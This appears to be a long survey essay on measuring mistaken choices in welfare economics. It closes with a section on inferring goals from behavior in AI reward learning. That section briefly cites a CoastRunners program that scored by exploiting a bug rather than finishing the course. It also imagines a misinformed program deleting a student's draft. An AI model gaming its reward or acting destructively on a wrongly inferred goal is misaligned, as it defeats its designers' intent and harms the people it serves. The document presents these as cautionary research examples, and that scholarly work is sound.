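The method assumes that people choose correctly once they have the information, which is hard to take for granted after the compound-interest videos. A person who has just read about electricity costs may give them more weight than she would after a month with the bulb, or she may want to please the researcher. If so, the $3 change in Beth's valuation is partly persuasion, and some of her measured loss isn't real. The economist also has to choose which facts to present. Ambuehl and colleagues cite calorie labels, which can lead people to eat more if they had been overestimating calories. Correcting that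 one belief could leave a person who already overeats worse off.

Information may also change choices very little. In *Are Consumers Poorly Informed about Fuel Economy?* (2019), Hunt Allcott and Christopher Knittel gave new-car shoppers information about fuel costs. This had no detectable effect on the average fuel economy of the cars they bought. The simplest explanation is that buyers already understood fuel costs well enough, but their errors may also have been too small to change which car they bought. Someone who likes a larger car enough to pay $2,000 more for it will buy it whether they think the extra fuel will cost $400 or $600.

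Less comfortingly, buyers may have taken in the information and not used it. People who learned the rule of 72 did roughly that. Their choices barely changed, and the researchers could tell from the plain promises that their errors were still large. Allcott and Knittel's result is good evidence that telling people about fuel costs won't lead them to buy more economical cars, but weaker evidence that they choose well without being told.

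### Choosing as the experts do

Experts already have the relevant knowledge and use it every day, so an economist can study what they buy instead of trying to teach everyone else. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2014) applied this idea to the kind of choice the headache shoppers face. A store's own brand may sell for a third of the national brand's price, according to *Informed Shoppers and Brand Premiums* (2014), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

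Bronnenberg and colleagues found that the average consumer chooses a national brand of headache remedy 26 percent of the time, but pharmacists only 9 percent. If everyone bought like a pharmacist, about two-thirds of the national brands' sales would disappear. An earlier draft, reported by the trade publication Pink Sheet (2013), predicted that the brands' market share would fall by less, 55 percent, and total spending on headache remedies by 15 percent, if every household's main shopper knew as much as a pharmacist or a doctor.

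A fall in spending can be larger than the gain in welfare. Suppose the brand costs $6 and the store's version $2, and that 17 out of 100 purchases would switch if everyone chose as pharmacists do. Buyers would save 17 × $4 = $68. That is the most the mistakes could have cost them, because some of these buyers may still like the brand a little once they know the facts, though not enough to pay $4 more for it. If the extra value they place on the brand is spread evenly between $0 and $4, they gain only $2 each on average by switching, or $34 in all.

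Even this assumes that ordinary shoppers would want what pharmacists want if they knew as much. Alabama Public Radio (2013) reported several reasons people gave for buying the national brand. One man didn't want his wife to think he was cheap, and a woman said that Bayer reminded her of her grandmother. Teaching them pharmacology wouldn't remove either reason. A lawyer said he would rather pay a couple of dollars extra than spend time finding out whether the pills differed. He would gain if someone told him for free, so he loses something by not knowing. But if finding out would take half an hour, he is probably right not to bother.

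Pharmacists may also differ from other people in ways that have little to do with knowledge. Working among generics all day might make anyone care less about familiar brands, and thrifty people might be more likely to become pharmacists. Studying several kinds of experts and products helps check whether knowledge explains the difference. National brands' share of purchases of staples such as salt and sugar is 12 percentage points lower among chefs than among similar people who aren't chefs. Bronnenberg and colleagues extended the analysis to 50 categories of health products and 241 of food and drink. They concluded that mistakes explain a sizable part of the extra money people spend on brand-name health products, but a much smaller part for most food and drink.

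This pattern fits the idea that the experts' knowledge is what matters. Few people can tell from taking a pill whether it is chemically the same as another, but anyone can compare two ketchups. Jesse Shapiro, who co-wrote the study, told the radio reporter that he buys Heinz because he likes it and thinks it is better than the store's version, a judgment that chefs and economists are not well placed to correct.

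Hunt Allcott, Benjamin Lockwood and Dmitry Taubinsky applied the expert benchmark to soda in *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax* (2019). They estimated how much less sugary drink people would buy if they knew as much about nutrition as dietitians do and had no trouble with self-control. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one for pain relievers because people who care about their health are more likely to learn about nutrition. Some of the difference in purchases between people who know a lot and people who know little may therefore come from their preferences. The researchers can adjust only for the preferences people report.

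The estimate also combines the effects of lacking knowledge and lacking self-control. Anyone who accepts Bernheim's argument that giving in to temptation need not be a mistake should count only the part due to lack of knowledge.

### Plans that are worse whatever happens

Some choices are bad by almost any standard, and an economist can measure their cost without a plain description, a lesson or an expert. For example, suppose an employer offers two health insurance plans with the same doctors and coverage but different deductibles, the amount a patient pays each year before the insurer starts to pay. One plan has a $500 deductible and costs $1,500 a year, and the other has a $1,000 deductible and costs $900.

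| Medical bills in the year | Total cost with the low deductible | Total cost with the high deductible | Extra cost of the low deductible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,500 | $900 | $600 |
| $500 | $2,000 | $1,400 | $600 |
| $750 | $2,000 | $1,650 | $350 |
| $1,000 or more | $2,000 | $1,900 | $100 |

The low-deductible plan costs more however sick the worker turns out to be, so she can't justify it by saying she dislikes risk or expects to be ill. Economists say the other plan dominates it. Anyone who takes the low-deductible plan loses between $100 and $600. If half the workers have no bills and half have bills over $1,000, the average loss is $350.

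Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2015), in *Do Individuals Make Sensible Health Insurance Decisions?*, studied employees choosing from a menu that included dominated plans. Most would have done better if they had been enrolled in the single plan with the lowest expected cost. People made similar choices in hypothetical experiments with far simpler menus, so the length of the menu doesn't seem to explain their choices. The researchers concluded that people knew very little about insurance and followed crude ideas about health risk and price instead of comparing what the plans would cost.

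The finding also casts doubt on a common use of revealed preference. No degree of risk aversion makes it sensible for a worker to pay $600 to lower her deductible by $500. An economist who sees that choice might still conclude that the worker is extremely averse to risk, and would then overestimate how much she would benefit from more generous insurance in general. Bhargava and colleagues question whether insurance choices reveal people's attitudes to risk at all.

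Other employers offer dominated plans too. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, compared the high-deductible and low-deductible plans that American firms offered. At 65 percent of firms, the high-deductible plan had a lower maximum cost for the year. At roughly half, it was the better choice across a wide range of medical needs, and choosing it would typically save more than $500 a year. They suggest that such menus can arise unintentionally. If people in the low-deductible plan have much higher average costs, perhaps because sicker workers choose it, and the employer passes the difference on in premiums, the plan may cost more than its extra coverage could ever be worth.

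This method needs the weakest assumptions of the four, but its table counts only total dollars over the year. A worker with no savings might manage an extra $50 a month in premiums but not a sudden bill for $1,000 in January. Another might know that with a high deductible she would put off seeing a doctor. For either worker, the low-deductible plan has an advantage that the table leaves out, so choosing it might not be a mistake. The simpler experiments make it unlikely that most people reason this way, but an employer who abolished the low-deductible plan could still hurt some workers.

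The method also applies only where one option dominates another. Ambuehl and colleagues point out that it can't help when the right choice depends on what a person wants. If the high-deductible plan cost $1,100 instead of $900, it would be $100 more expensive than the other plan in a bad year and $400 cheaper in a good one. Either plan could then be a sensible choice for some workers. Many of the same people would presumably still choose for bad reasons, but the economist could no longer identify them from the plans they picked.

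The losses from one kind of choice also cannot be treated in isolation. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) examines the link between choosing dominated health plans and failing to collect an employer's matching retirement contributions, using a survey and records from 2014 to 2017 for employees of a large public university. If the same people do both, an average loss of a few hundred dollars per worker on each decision may mean a much larger loss for a smaller group.

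Finally, some of what a buyer loses may go to other people. The $350 that the average worker overpays for insurance goes to the employer or holds down what other workers pay, and most of the extra $4 for branded pills goes to the manufacturer and the store. But if Beth buys the wrong light bulb, the power station burns more fuel than it needed to. A planner who cares about the buyer will want to correct her choice in all of these cases, but one who adds up gains and losses across the whole population has to find out how much of her loss went to other people.

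## Sugden's case against correcting preferences

All of these measurements compare what a person chose with what she would have chosen without the mistake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this error-free choice may not exist, because someone who reasoned perfectly might still choose differently in different settings. They take the term "preference purification" from Hausman and use it for any method that reconstructs what people would prefer if they reasoned without error. They apply the term to Köszegi and Rabin's method and consider Bernheim and Rangel's similar.

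### The inner rational agent

One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others were given a mug and asked whether they would sell it back for each of those sums. Every student could go home with either a mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the students who chose and $7.12 for those who were given one first. The difference looks irrational, but nothing in the experiment shows whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

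The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler think governments should "nudge" people toward better choices without removing any options. They want to make people better off "as judged by themselves." They base that judgment on the choices people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, a standard close to Harsanyi's true preferences.

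The standard is useful to a planner only if those ideal choices don't depend on the setting. If the arrangement of a cafeteria counter would sway even an ideal chooser, the planner can't use her choices to decide how to arrange it. Infante and colleagues conclude that behavioral welfare economists treat each person as a perfectly consistent chooser inside a psychological shell that distorts what she does. They call this chooser the inner rational agent, and claim only that the method works as if it existed, not that anyone literally believes in it.

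Infante and colleagues object that nobody has explained how the inner agent reasons. Psychologists can explain why people buy prominently displayed goods by showing how the display directs attention. Calling one way of directing attention correct adds nothing to that explanation. They also doubt that economists can identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic responses. Reflective thinking evolved later and seems to support the automatic kind, so they see no reason to expect it to produce a complete and consistent set of preferences by itself.

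### SuperReasoner in the cafeteria

When Joe chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria, he takes whichever is at the front of the counter. The cafeteria's director wants to arrange the food so that Joe gets what he would choose if he reasoned perfectly. To work out what that is, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact. They ask whether SuperReasoner would choose the same food however the director arranged the counter.

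He might not if he thinks of his options as "the cake at the front" and "the cake at the back." These could be different things to him, just as a sandwich ordered at one o'clock could differ from one ordered at four. The game theorist Michael Bacharach argued that decision theory doesn't specify which things to treat as the same.

Suppose, however, that SuperReasoner agrees that a dish's position is no reason to value it more. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If he concludes that the fruit is better, he has the self-control to take it wherever it is. But he may reach no conclusion, because nobody has shown that a formula can combine health and enjoyment into a single score. He still feels Joe's inclination to take whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning if he follows it, even if that means taking cake one day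 and fruit the next.

An economist could reply that a rational person must rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner could meet this requirement by inventing a ranking, but the director could not find out which one he would invent, and she would have no reason to think that Joe had held it all along.

The thought experiment shows that an economist can't infer an error merely from the display's effect on Joe's choice. Reasoning may still settle some such choices. If cake made Joe seriously ill, SuperReasoner would presumably take the fruit every time.

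### False beliefs about facts

SuperReasoner also knows more than Joe, and his knowledge doesn't depend on how anyone arranges the counter. If the first headache shopper had the same powers, she would know how well the generic works and buy it wherever the store put it. If she also had a vague liking for the brand that she couldn't weigh against the price, perfect reasoning might not settle her choice, but she would no longer buy the brand in the belief that it worked better.

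Infante and colleagues accept a similar case. Energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. It seems reasonable to call this a mistake, because for any given quantity we can rank the tariffs by price without knowing anything about the customer's judgments, which we can't do for apples and chocolate bars.

In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, a reply to critics of his 2018 book, Sugden also discusses Norma, who takes the box of pears because she thinks it holds bananas. He grants that correcting her choice "may be unexceptionable." Norma's box holds pears whatever she thinks is in it, so we have a standard for correcting her belief that we lack for her tastes, even if, as Sugden says, people's thoughts about facts vary with context as their tastes do.

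Economists can also attribute a false belief to someone who doesn't have one. Infante and colleagues discuss four gambles, devised by the economist Maurice Allais, which the statistician Leonard Savage described as tickets in a lottery:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
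| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 but gamble 4 to gamble 3, which violates expected utility theory. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in gambles 1 and 2, and the same in gambles 3 and 4, so they shouldn't affect either choice. On the other tickets, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 to gamble 4.

People who make these choices could be described as giving too much weight to the difference between a 99 percent chance and certainty. The economists Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker would treat such weights as errors. To help a doctor choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, they would estimate the weights from the patient's earlier survey answers and replace them with the true probabilities. But the people who choose gambles 1 and 4 know the probabilities, because the experimenter has just told them. They act as if they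 had false beliefs, yet if we asked them the chance of drawing ticket 1, they would say 1 percent.

Savage first chose gambles 1 and 4, then decided on reflection that his preference for gamble 4 had been an error. Infante and colleagues don't object to his changing his mind, but they see no proof that everyone who reflected would have to agree with him. They would let the doctor adjust the patient's answers to fit a model, provided nobody claims that the patient had the adjusted preferences all along.

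Sugden and Bernheim disagree about whether the experiment on compound interest found real false beliefs. If Norman fails a test on compound interest, Bernheim trusts the price Norman puts on a plain promise of $24, not the lower price he puts on the equivalent investment. Sugden replies that a final payment and a rate of return are two equally good ways of describing an investment. He doubts that someone untrained in finance first works out the payment and then decides what it is worth. He says it is a kind of elitism to infer that people make everyday mistakes from their ignorance of the mathematics.

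Bernheim answers that Norman cares about how much money he gives up now and gets later. Bernheim suggests checking whether people who see only the interest rate would pay to learn the final amount, and whether people who see only the final amount would pay to learn the rate. He seems right that the final amount matters more to most people, since they spend dollars, not rates of return. But Sugden is right that a failed test doesn't show what Norman expected. If Norman says he expects $19, he has a false belief about the investment, but if he has no expectation, it is harder to say what his error was.

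### Hausman's reply

In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer a reply from Hausman. He describes Joe as someone who cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks we can conclude, without imagining an inner agent, that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do.

Infante and colleagues add that Joe values small pleasures and thinks people should sometimes be spontaneous. When he looks in the mirror at his expanding waist, he regrets the cake. But if he had come to the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have stood at the counter and regretted that he couldn't buy it. If we asked him which setting brings out his true self, his answer might depend on where he was at the time.

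Hausman also suggests experiments that present the options without bias. But two apparently fair methods can give conflicting results. People may choose one option over another yet put a higher dollar value on the one they rejected. Economists call this preference reversal, and neither method is obviously the biased one.

Infante and colleagues have the stronger argument as long as Joe knows what he is eating. His regret when he looks in the mirror is a later judgment, and we have no more reason to favor it than Norma's regret when she wanted a pear and then changed her mind. But suppose Joe thinks the cake has 200 calories when it has 700, and would take the fruit at the same counter if he knew. We could then call his choice a mistake without deciding whether his judgment at the mirror or at the counter reflects his true self.

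### Constructed judgments and Bernheim's test

Bernheim agrees with much of Sugden's criticism. He describes "true preferences" and a constant inner sensation of utility as fictions, which may be useful in a model but which he doesn't think we should take literally. He also dislikes the idea that each person contains several selves with different preferences, which he compares to a mild multiple personality disorder. He thinks a person constructs her judgments when she needs them. The weight she gives each part of her experience can then change with whatever is on her mind, so even her direct judgments may vary. Consistent choices may only mean that she weighs things in much the same way each time.

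His test of mistakes doesn't require Norma to have a ranking of fruit before she chooses. An economist only has to see what she takes once she has looked in the boxes, and she can construct that judgment on the spot:

| What she chooses after looking | What an economist can conclude about the yellow box |
|---|---|
| Always the apples | She was worse off for taking it |
| Always the pears | Her confusion did no harm |
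| The apples in some settings, the pears in others | Nobody can say whether she was worse off |

In the last case, the test still counts her original choice as a mistake, because she would knowingly take the apples in some setting. Removing that choice does no harm, since P\* can't rank the boxes anyway when her informed choices conflict. The test therefore still works as a rule for discarding bad evidence, even if people have no true preferences. But a choice that fails the test did not necessarily make the person worse off.

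Sugden objects that even this test relies on correct reasoning that Norma never did, which would have led her to the red box. That is true, but the reasoning is very simple. She has to know which box holds the apples and take that box if she wants apples. She doesn't need a formula for combining health and enjoyment.

Johanna Thoma defends Bernheim and Rangel's approach in a similar way. She takes a person's corrected preferences to be those the person would reach by reasoning well, with good information, from their current interests. Sugden answers that those interests may also change from moment to moment. If so, some of the person's options will remain unranked. But when the person's interests are stable, as the first headache shopper's wish for cheap relief presumably is, better information can still show that they chose the wrong means.

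### The opportunity criterion

Sugden proposes judging policies by what people can choose rather than by what they would prefer. On his opportunity criterion, a person is better off if her new menu contains everything on her old menu and something more.

| | What Joe can buy for $3 |
|---|---|
| Menu A | Cake or fruit |
| Menu B | Cake, fruit or soup |
| Menu C | Cake or soup |

B contains everything in A and C, so it is better for Joe than either, even if he takes cake on Monday and fruit on Tuesday, and takes soup only when it is at the front of the counter. The criterion doesn't rank A against C, because each has something the other lacks. Unlike P\*, it uses no information about Joe's choices, so it doesn't matter whether they are consistent.

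Sugden compares this to choosing a pension at the age of thirty. A financial adviser can say that a larger pension is better than a smaller one without knowing what her client will want at seventy. The client may spend the money on a cruise or nursing care, or leave it to a home for stray dogs. Sugden thinks economists should advise citizens in the same way. He calls his approach contractarian because it addresses people deciding what rules to agree on, rather than a planner deciding what is good for them.

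In a market, one person's choices affect what others can buy. If more shoppers want the generic pill and its price rises, each has fewer options than before. Sugden therefore tests a whole market by considering every trade that any group of people could make among themselves using their own goods. The market passes if, for each of these trades, it either already allows the trade or offers at least one member of the group something clearly better.

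The criterion fits poorly with people who want fewer options. The woman who plans to wait for Thursday's treat, for example, might pay someone to remove Tuesday's. Sugden concedes that he says relatively little in his book about people who acknowledge such problems, and that he may have been too quick to doubt that they are common.

### When a buyer has been misled

If the store stops selling the branded pill, both headache shoppers have a smaller menu, so both are worse off by the opportunity criterion. A government that used this criterion wouldn't need to find out which shopper has a false belief and which likes the box. But the criterion measures only what shoppers can buy, so it leaves out the $2 that the first shopper loses by buying the brand instead of the generic.

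The criterion works less well when a seller lies. Suppose one store sells a working pill for $5 and a sugar pill, falsely labeled as medicine, for $3. A second store sells the same pills at the same prices with honest labels. If a menu consists of the things a shopper can take home, the two stores offer the same menu, and the false label makes no difference under the criterion. If it instead consists of what she thinks she can take home, the dishonest store offers a better menu, because she thinks she can get a working pill there for $3.

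Sugden has another argument that would support a law against false labels. He says most people would admit that they don't read all the small print in their insurance contracts, so they could reasonably approve of a regulator who makes insurers display the important clauses clearly. People also know that they can't test pills at home, so they could approve of a law against false labels for the same reason. This is a good argument for the law, but it depends on buyers knowing they can be fooled, not on the size of their menus.

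Sugden insists that if a policy is supposed to correct people's errors, they must recognize the errors as their own. Sunstein supports rules that force manufacturers to make more fuel-efficient cars, because he thinks buyers pay too little attention to fuel costs even when a label states them. Sugden asks whether the buyers themselves agree. If they don't, he says, a contractarian can't defend the rules as a way of giving them what they want.

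The condition is hard to meet when a person doesn't know she is wrong. The first headache shopper would not agree that she underrates the generic until someone persuaded her that it works as well as the brand. She would then buy the generic, and nobody would need to take the brand off the shelf.

### Informing people or overriding them

Telling both shoppers the facts helps the first as much as removing the brand would, and lets the second keep buying what she likes. Whoever informs them needs to know how well the pills work, but doesn't need to know anyone's tastes.

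Giving people information doesn't always prevent mistakes, though. There is no time to explain British traffic to a man stepping in front of a bus. The shopper may not believe what she hears, or she may learn it and fail to use it, as many people did with the rule of 72. Someone then has to decide whether to override her choice. Goodin trusted officials to judge such cases partly because officials have no failures of their own to excuse.

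In *Knowledge and Freedom*, Grossmann (2024) studied how people use this kind of power. In his first experiment, one participant had to choose between a sure sum and a lottery whose odds he didn't fully know. Before choosing, he watched the lottery run a number of times, which Grossmann varied. A second participant knew the odds and could let him choose or impose one of the options. Her pay didn't depend on what he got. The second participants intervened less when the chooser knew more, and full knowledge cut the rate of intervention by more than 60 percent.

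A larger experiment told some overseers which option the chooser would prefer if he were informed. They used this information, but their own preferences influenced their decisions about as much. They also favored the sure sum. When the overseer and the chooser both preferred it, she imposed it in 79.6 percent of cases, but when both preferred the lottery, she imposed the lottery in only 52.2 percent. Grossmann suggests that people may find it easier to impose an option that nobody can regret.

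The overseers could also decide what to tell the chooser. Grossmann's model shows why one of them might keep quiet. She values each option at

φ × (her own utility from it) + (1 − φ) × (the chooser's utility from it)

where φ is the weight she gives her own taste and each person's utility is 1 for the option he or she prefers and 0 for the other. Suppose she prefers the sure sum and knows that he would prefer the lottery if he understood the odds. The sure sum is then worth φ to her and the lottery 1 − φ. If φ is more than one half, she is pleased when he chooses the sure sum by mistake, and she has a reason not to correct him.

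Most overseers provided information, and being able to intervene made no difference to how much they provided. The minority who withheld it were more likely to override the chooser, and they tended to believe that his mistakes would favor the option they themselves liked. About 3.3 percent seemed to withhold information to give themselves a reason to intervene.

The overseers were not officials, and they were deciding about a lottery for a stranger. An official who has to explain her decisions in public may be more careful. But the overseers imposed their own tastes on other people even though they knew the odds and had no money at stake. A regulator who cares nothing for brands could do the same to the second headache shopper by banning the branded pill, while sincerely believing that she was only correcting a mistake about the generic.

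## What mistaken choices mean for AI systems that learn from behavior

Suppose the first headache shopper lets a computer program buy her pills. She never tells it what she wants, so it has to work that out from her past purchases. An economist looking at her receipts has the same problem, but the program will also act on its answer every time she has a headache. Computer scientists call this task reward learning, which means using human behavior or feedback to infer a numerical goal for an AI system to pursue.

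### Inferring a goal from behavior

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. A program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Simple reward functions often lead to behavior the designer didn't intend. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a program for the game CoastRunners that never finished the course, because it found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles.

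Inverse reinforcement learning takes a person's observed behavior and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give programs goals that would make them behave well. They pointed out that a reward function is often a much shorter description of someone's behavior than a list of their actions in every situation. It can also be more useful. If it captures the shopper's wish for cheap relief, a program can use it to buy for her in a store she has never visited.

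*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) compares inverse reinforcement learning to revealed preference and distinguishes two uses for the method. A program that only has to imitate the shopper can model her as loving the brand, even if she doesn't, and still buy exactly what she would have bought. But a program meant to help her get what she wants has to infer her preferences correctly.

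To infer a reward from behavior, the program needs a rule for how people act on what they want. Skalse and Abate list the three most common. One says that people always take the best action. Another allows random slips, but makes costly slips rarer than cheap ones. The third treats people as if they valued some randomness in their own actions as well as the results. When there are only two options, the rule that allows random slips gives the logistic formula

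P(she chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (value of A − value of B)))

where e is about 2.718 and α is the noise parameter. If α is 0, she chooses by tossing a coin. The larger α is, the more reliably she takes the option she values more. With more than two options, the chance of each is proportional to e^(α × its expected utility), which is the form that Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use.

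### A taste the shopper doesn't have

The first headache shopper expects a net value of $4 from the brand and $3 from the generic, because she thinks the generic works less often than it does. If α is 1 and we measure value in dollars, she buys the brand with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73

She buys the brand 73 percent of the time, and the program correctly infers that it seems $1 better to her. The program uses the correct probability that each pill works, 0.9, and assumes that she does too. Since the brand costs $2 more and still seems $1 better, the program attributes to her a taste for the brand, worth $3, that she does not have.

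The program calculates that the brand is worth $9 + $3 − $5 = $7 to her and the generic $6, so it buys the brand every time and she loses $2 every time. When she shopped for herself, her average loss was only 0.73 × $2 = $1.46, because random slips led her to buy the generic 27 percent of the time.

Watching her for longer doesn't help the program distinguish her from the second shopper, who knows the facts and likes the box. If the prices change, she will buy the brand 88 percent of the time when it costs $1 more than the generic, half the time at $3 more and 27 percent of the time at $4 more. The second shopper would buy at the same rates if she were equally prone to slips, so more purchases would only narrow the program's estimate around $3.

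The program's close fit to her purchases isn't reassuring either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a standard model can fit any pattern of behavior in which every action has some chance of occurring. If people don't choose the way the model assumes, it still yields a definite reward function, but that function may not be theirs.

Some ambiguity would remain even if the model were right. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behavior can reveal a reward function only up to a term that depends on the person's situation. For example, adding $5 to the value of both pills changes none of the shopper's choices. Over a series of choices, one can also add a bonus when she reaches a situation and subtract it, adjusted for discounting, when she leaves. Skalse and Abate prove that changes like these leave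 the ranking of all possible ways of behaving unchanged, so they do no harm, unlike the shopper's imaginary taste, which puts the wrong pill first.

### Why behavior alone can't separate goals from errors

Someone might hope that a program could work out a person's errors and goals together, if it saw enough of her behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that it can't without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns what she wants into what she does. The planner includes all her good reasoning, false beliefs and bad habits. If π is her behavior, a planner and a reward function are a possible explanation of it whenever

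p(R) = π

Even if a program knew what a person would do in every situation, it couldn't work out her reward function from that alone. Any reward function fits her behavior if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behavior regardless.

Suppose the shopper makes no slips and always buys the brand. The first three explanations in this table are Armstrong and Mindermann's. The fourth is the sensible one, and the fifth reverses both parts of the fourth.

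| What she wants | How she acts | What a program serving her would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | She buys the brand whatever she wants | Anything |
| To do exactly what she does | She takes the action with the most immediate reward | The brand |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | She takes the action with the least immediate reward | Anything but the brand |
| Relief and money | She chooses the best option, but underrates the generic | The generic |
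| Headaches and poverty | She chooses the worst option, but underrates the generic | An expensive pill that doesn't work |

All five predict the same purchases. Most people would dismiss four of them as contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that this doesn't help:

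1. Take the shortest explanation that fits her behavior.
2. Apply its planner to its reward function, which gives her behavior.
3. Add a few lines of code to turn her behavior into any of the first three explanations in the table.
4. Each of those explanations is therefore at most a few lines longer than the shortest one, whatever that is.

The last explanation is also about as simple as the sensible one, because reversing both parts takes hardly any code. So a program can't determine whether people want relief or headaches by preferring the simpler explanation.

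Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the first three. It has to specify how strongly each bias affects a person, including why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They offer this as a conjecture because nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation. The result also requires a reasonable programming language, since in an invented language the sensible explanation could be a single symbol. But the problem of the reversed goal doesn't depend on the conjecture. They also find that counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the contrived explanations.

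People nevertheless judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from behavior alone. In one of their examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but Bob is betting as if he had the one hand that beats it. She calls his bet. Her call is consistent with opposite goals: she may want his money and think he probably doesn't have that hand, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think he does. We could see what she does when she knows Bob's cards, much as an economist might tell a shopper the facts and watch her choose again, but we would still be assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

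The result is less discouraging than it sounds, because nobody has to learn from behavior without assumptions. Köszegi and Rabin could infer Fiona's belief about the coin because they assumed that she didn't care how it landed. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, but such assumptions aren't all equally doubtful. We can very safely assume that the shopper doesn't want headaches. It is much harder to tell whether she likes the box, and a wrong assumption about that costs her money.

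### Inferring beliefs and goals together

Evans and colleagues make the problem manageable by allowing only a few kinds of error. Their model describes a person by her utilities, beliefs, noise parameter and how heavily she discounts later rewards. It assigns each combination a prior probability, which is then updated based on her behavior.

In one example, a person takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian cafe. She may be avoiding a donut store that would tempt her, or she may have headed for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed, then settled for the cafe. The model assigns a probability to each explanation. In another example, someone goes to a donut store on two trips and to the cafe on one. The model assigns a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, because she may have given in to temptation on the other two trips. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54 percent also thought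 she preferred the cafe.

This agreement suggests that the model interprets behavior roughly as people do, but people could be wrong in the same way. Evans and colleagues wanted future work to find a better standard than other people's judgments. The model also treats the utilities before discounting as what the person really values. Bernheim would object that this assumes the patient point of view is correct.

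The prior probabilities matter a great deal when behavior can't distinguish the explanations. Suppose the pill-buying program allows for two possibilities, that the shopper has the false belief or that she likes the box, and gives them equal odds at the start. Both predict the same purchases, so the odds will still be equal after a thousand headaches. The program can then compare what each purchase would be worth:

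| | If she has the false belief | If she likes the box | Average at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the brand | $4 | $7 | $5.50 |
| Buy the generic | $6 | $6 | $6.00 |
| Find out which is true, then buy the right pill | $6 | $7 | $6.50 |

If the system thinks the shopper is as likely to like the box as not, it should buy the generic. It should buy the brand only if it thinks the chance that she likes the box is more than two thirds, and it can't learn from her purchases whether she does. Finding out is worth 50 cents per purchase, so asking her is worthwhile from the first purchase if answering takes less than 50 cents' worth of her time and trouble.

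Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, relied less heavily on prior odds by first learning people's beliefs from tasks with a known goal. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The researchers knew where each player was supposed to land, so they could look for the version of the game's physics in which the player's actions made the most sense. Players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did.

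The researchers then used this to help the players. When a player pressed a button, the program worked out where she expected the craft to go and fired whichever thruster would actually take it there. Players landed more often and crashed less with this help. When asked whether the game carried out their intended actions, they gave an average rating of 2.75 on a seven-point scale without help and 5.25 with it.

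In separate simulations, Reddy and colleagues tried learning beliefs and goals at the same time. This did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Even knowing the goal isn't enough if there is only one, because a belief that every button leads to the flags would then explain anything a player does. The researchers therefore used several landing sites.

The landing results show that the inferred beliefs were useful, but not that the players held them. Someone who knows how fast the craft falls but can't react in time might also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the true physics and still plan with a simpler version. The difference may not matter for helping someone land, but it would matter for correcting a player by telling her the facts, because she might already know them.

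A known error can sometimes reveal more about a person's preferences than good reasoning would. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person would avoid a hole whichever reward she preferred, so her path would reveal nothing about her preferences. An optimist risks falling in to reach the reward she values more, so an observer who knows she is an optimist can tell which reward that is.

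### Learning people's errors from data

Researchers have also tried to avoid specifying people's errors in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, explain why assuming the wrong error can be worse than assuming none. Suppose a student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. A program that allowed only for impatience might conclude that she enjoys writing at night, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

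Shah and colleagues instead trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that she plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that she is close to rational or that the program knows her goal in some of the tasks.

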